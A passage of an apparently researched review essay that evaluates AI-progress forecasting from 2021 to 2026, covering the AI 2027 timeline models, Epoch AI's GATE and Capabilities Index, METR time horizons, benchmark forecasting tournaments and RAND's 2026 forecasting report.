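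A critic also ran the original model backwards, which is an easy way to test it. With its central settings, the model implied that AI research in early 2025 was moving about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the two models with one. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the new model has 33 parameters, while METR's has 8. Changing just one of the 33, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In mid-2026, the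 forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made their timelines slightly shorter again.

These revisions don't discredit the approach. Lifland and his colleagues published their assumptions and code, so outsiders could find the problems. They couldn't have located the disputed step if the forecast had been only a survey answer of "2028". But the forecast date depends heavily on a few judgments that a reader could easily mistake for results.

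### GATE and the economics of automation

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI modeled a different question, the economic effects of automation. *GATE* (2025) joins a model of AI development based on computing power to a model of which tasks AI can automate and a model of economic growth. The three form a loop in which investment pays for computing power, developers use it to train and run more capable systems, those systems automate more tasks and raise output, and the larger economy can invest more. The main result, in Epoch AI's summary, is large investment in AI followed by economic growth.

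Researchers can measure past spending and computing power, but not yet how much computing power it would take to automate most of the economy or how quickly investors would respond. Modelers have to assume values for these. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* puts the number of parameters at over forty, so many different combinations of values could fit the same short history and produce different forecasts.

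Epoch AI deals with this partly by letting readers change the settings in an online version and see how the results change. This helps them find out which assumptions matter, but not which are correct. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, called its assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of AI models controversial and asked for a clearer account of how running costs rise with model size. He still thought it valuable because explicit equations give economists "a starting point to argue about".

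### Whether combining improves accuracy

Neither model shows that combining data with judgment makes forecasts of AI more accurate. Most of the dates in the AI 2027 forecast are still in the future, and the arrival of a superhuman coder will test the forecasts only once. If it comes in 2030, Lifland's adjusted forecast will have been more accurate than his April models, but one success could easily be luck.

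A proper test of combining judgment with statistics would need many AI questions with known answers. For each one, researchers would need a forecast from a statistical model, an independent one from people, and a combined one made before the outcome was known. No such test seems to exist for AI progress. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists ways to validate forecasting models among the things the field needs to build. Benchmark scores would suit such a test because dozens come in every year and most have a simple trend line.

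AI systems may make the experiment cheaper. By late 2026, the best systems forecast nearly as well as teams of professional forecasters in tournaments on general questions. These tournaments don't show how well the systems forecast AI progress, however.

Such systems share features with both statistical and judgmental methods. They compute their forecasts from data, but much of that data is text that human forecasters also rely on, such as news reports and arguments. Researchers could ask one to adjust a trend line on hundreds of benchmark questions, which would be too many for a panel of experts. They would have to use questions whose answers were still unknown when the system was trained, because otherwise it might repeat answers from its training data.

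## What became of the priorities, 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026, researchers did much of the work the agenda had called for, but few seem to have done it because of the agenda. Most of the later work came from people who wanted to know how fast language models were improving and ran into the same problems of validation and measurement.

### Citations and follow-up work

Zhang and colleagues' survey paper, also titled *Forecasting AI Progress*, cites the agenda once, in the introduction, to support the point that governing AI requires people to monitor its progress. The agenda could not have shaped the survey, because the researchers finished collecting answers in March 2020, months before the agenda's preprint appeared.

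*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a sum of S-shaped curves to the history of AI. Its review of earlier work appears to credit the agenda with survey evidence that conference attendance affected every forecast. The agenda's Delphi study had no such data. Jin and colleagues probably meant to cite the survey that Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran at three AI conferences in 2018, which fits the description.

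The agenda also appears in lists of project ideas. Aird's *A central directory for open research questions* put it under AI policy, strategy and governance. Aird later wrote that he was not sure of any case in which someone had picked a project from the directory and finished it. His remark covers dozens of lists, so it is weak evidence about this one. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative's *Miscellaneous and Meta X-Risk Overview* (2022) suggested the agenda to applicants for a summer fellowship, but the organizers took part of their list from Aird's directory, so the second listing adds little to the first.

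Some of the five authors continued with related work. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) estimated how quickly AI systems were getting better at learning from limited practice, and found that their efficiency on Atari games had doubled every 10 to 18 months. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined why newer language models scored higher than older ones trained with the same computing power. Most of the newer models' advantage disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on the kind of task in the test. This finding is directly relevant to the panel's question about the quality of a benchmark's signal. Gruetzemacher now runs the Transformative Futures Institute and still works on forecasting and foresight, according to *Ross Gruetzemacher*,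 his profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### Benchmark forecasts and their outcomes

The best early validation work came from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the 2022 forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Only progress on a test of robust image recognition fell short of the forecast.

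The MATH result appeared on 30 June, the forecast's target date. If its developers had released it a day later, the forecasters would have looked much more accurate without understanding AI any better. Luck of this kind matters when a forecast is scored on a single date, which is a good reason to score many forecasts over several years.

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) compares several groups' forecasts of AI performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The Metaculus community did best, just ahead of Steinhardt, who had registered his forecasts in July 2022. AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came next, then the tournament's superforecasters, and the Hypermind group came last. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had proposed a similar comparison, with different methods tried on the same questions. But the Hypermind group made its forecasts in 2021, before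 the surprises of 2022, so the ranking partly reflects how much each group knew when it made its forecasts.

The tournament itself ran in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized it, asked superforecasters and experts in various fields about short-term developments as well as catastrophic risks. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to AI doing as well as it did by mid-2025:

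| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results are not independent, because general improvements in language models raised all of them. A forecaster who underestimated those improvements would have done badly on all four.

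The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved, including those outside AI. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill therefore gave them no advantage on AI, where knowledge of the subject may have mattered more.

"Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" raised the hope that accuracy on short-term questions might show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The tournament gives little support for this. Participants' short-term accuracy had little relation to their estimates of existential risk, so giving more weight to the better short-term forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about risk, which also persisted through months of structured discussion.

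### Forecasts that have not come due

The abstract of *Forecasting AI Progress* lists the validation of "partially unresolved" forecasts among the highest priorities. One way to examine such forecasts is to track how people revise them. If a forecaster already expects to move her predicted date earlier next year, she should move it now. Good forecasts can jump after a surprise, but they should not drift in the same direction year after year.

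AI timelines have a mixed record on this test. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 survey with their own method and put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2058. The researchers they newly contacted in 2019 gave 2060. The 49 people who answered both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group is so small that the change could be random. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that surveys in 2022 and 2023 gave 2060 and 2047, and that the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

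The survey date barely changed for six years and then moved by 13 years in a single year, which could be a sensible response to the surprises of that year. The Metaculus forecasters seem more likely to have been too slow to update. A large revision shows that forecasters no longer believe the old date, but it doesn't show that the new one is right.

Part of a long-range forecast can occasionally be checked early. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) at the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81% or more, and a quarter put it at 30% or less. In November 2026, a year after the institute published these figures, AI helped to prove one of the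 seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

How to score the experts depends on the exact wording of the question, which RAND paraphrases as AI "solving" a problem. If a proof produced with substantial help from AI is enough, the answer is yes. If AI had to work alone, someone would have to establish how people and machines divided the work. If the question required a prize, it could not be scored yet, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding one.

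The Brier score, a standard measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the answer is yes, an expert who said 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² = 0.04, and one who said 30% scores 0.49. The first expert gave yes 2.7 times the probability that the second did (0.81/0.30), so someone who had trusted the two equally should now put about 73% on the first being the better guide. That is a modest update, and events that an expert puts at 30% should still happen three times in ten.

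The result also came 14 years before the deadline. An expert could have given an 81% chance of a proof by 2040 while thinking one in 2026 almost impossible, so a good score on this question doesn't show that anyone foresaw how soon the proof would come. Forecasts for several earlier dates would test that better.

### Time horizons

The time horizon is probably the most influential new measure of AI progress since the agenda. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) of METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, ranging from a few seconds of work to many hours. They timed skilled people on many of them, estimated the rest, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, they then fitted an S-shaped curve:

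chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, which is why METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon.

With a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7, the formula gives about an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. These values are close to those of the best system in March 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic could therefore start their forecast from 15 minutes, using an 80% success rate, while other people quoted an hour, using a 50% rate on the same curve.

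Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date, which gave the doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and about 10-fold at the second.

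The old trend, a doubling every seven months, would have taken a one-hour time horizon in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. METR found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Lifland and Jurkovic's doubling time of 4.5 months was much closer to the new rate than seven months was, though still too slow. This success does not test their more speculative step from time horizons to a superhuman coder.

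Part of the change may come from the test itself, because METR replaced some of its tasks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems with results on both the old and new versions of the test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that relationship held for the whole trend, a seven-month doubling time on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one for the same AI systems.

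Seven systems are too few for a precise correction, and METR's November results again use newer, harder tasks. But even the top of Costa's interval would only reduce seven months to five, so the revision he studied can't explain the whole fall to 3.6 months. Progress on these tasks has very probably sped up.

### Combining benchmarks and joining the data

The 2020 panel thought highly of combining benchmarks into measures that allow comparison with people. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines benchmarks using a form of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Only two panel members had rated item response theory, so its lack of prominence in the 2020 results was weak evidence against it.

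Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question in an exam and model an AI system's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the score rises with capability. A computer chooses the values that best fit all the available scores together. Two systems that never took the same test can then go on one scale, as long as other systems connect their tests. This deals with the problem that ruined SuperGLUE as a long-term indicator, because researchers can add a harder benchmark when the old one fills up.

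METR's formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people need for it, whereas Epoch AI estimates difficulty from AI systems' scores. A time horizon of four hours therefore corresponds to an amount of human working time, while a point on Epoch AI's index has no natural unit. Neither measure provides everything the panel wanted, because METR's covers mainly software and Epoch AI's has no built-in comparison with people.

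The S-shaped curve is a modeling choice, and it can matter. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the scale implied by Epoch AI's formula, the slope between the two tests was 0.98, where 1 would mean that the new test only adds a constant amount of difficulty. In raw percentages, the slope was 1.31. This is mildly encouraging for the S-shaped curve, but the confidence interval for the 0.98 slope ran from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa calculates that researchers would need about 23 systems tested on both benchmarks, chosen to cover the same range of scores, to reliably detect a 10% departure from a slope of 1.

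An index also inherits any errors in the scores it combines. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions and GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time. This suggests that the model had seen some of the test during training, in which case part of its score reflected memory.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked for a shared repository of indicators. Public data has improved a great deal, especially Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which Our World in Data, Giattino's employer, republishes, but data on different indicators is still hard to combine. Costa assembled records for 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with openly available weights had compute estimates but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon but only eight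 had a compute estimate, and none of those eight was released in 2026.

A forecaster who wants to know how much capability a given amount of compute produces has seven usable cases, most of them not recent. The obstacle in 2020 was that nobody had measured many of the relevant quantities. Companies now know their compute figures but don't publish them, and better measurement by outsiders can only partly fix that.

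METR also produced most of the records, 52 of the 71 measurements and estimates that Costa counts. Costa chose his 62 systems for this analysis, so the exact share would differ in another sample. If METR's tasks suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 will be too high, so a second group that measured time horizons independently would be very useful.

### Forecasts for decision makers

RAND's 2026 report is the closest thing to a successor to the agenda. It again recommends validation, forecasts of intermediate milestones, more robust measures of capability, and forecasts that help people make decisions. Its chapters on forecasting methods and validation do not cite the 2021 paper, but they do cite Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which Grace had shown to be invalid ten years earlier. This citation is a small example of why "Forecasting AI Progress" called for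 careful literature reviews before almost anything else.

The agreement between the two agendas is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models wrote most of RAND's report, with researchers directing, checking and revising the text. These models learned from the existing literature, where complaints about validation and benchmarks are common. The report is therefore better read as a summary of what the field already thought than as independent support for the same view.

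The RAND researchers go further than the 2020 agenda on how forecasts could become useful. They point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead, such as how timelines would differ under another level of investment or a diplomatic agreement. This would make forecasts more relevant but harder to validate, because forecasts for conditions that never occur can't be checked against outcomes.

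The researchers also distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. An official worried about dangerous capabilities should watch for the first date, while one responsible for retraining workers can wait for signs of the later ones.

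Gruetzemacher and colleagues had proposed asking policy professionals which past targets would have helped them. RAND's exercises in 2024 instead had participants respond to imagined AI developments. The participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. So forecasts can affect decisions, but the exercises did not test which kinds of forecast lead to better decisions.

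The RAND researchers also propose agreeing in advance on events that should make officials reconsider their plans. One example is an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks without help. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. The trigger could come later, because a 50% success rate on METR's tidy tasks is a lower standard than dependable work on a real project. Even so, the date is close enough to be a problem for the slower parts of both agendas. The studies with horizons of five to ten years that Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended in 2020 would only now be starting to produce results, and the RAND researchers accept that much of their proposed research would finish too late to help under the shortest credible timelines.
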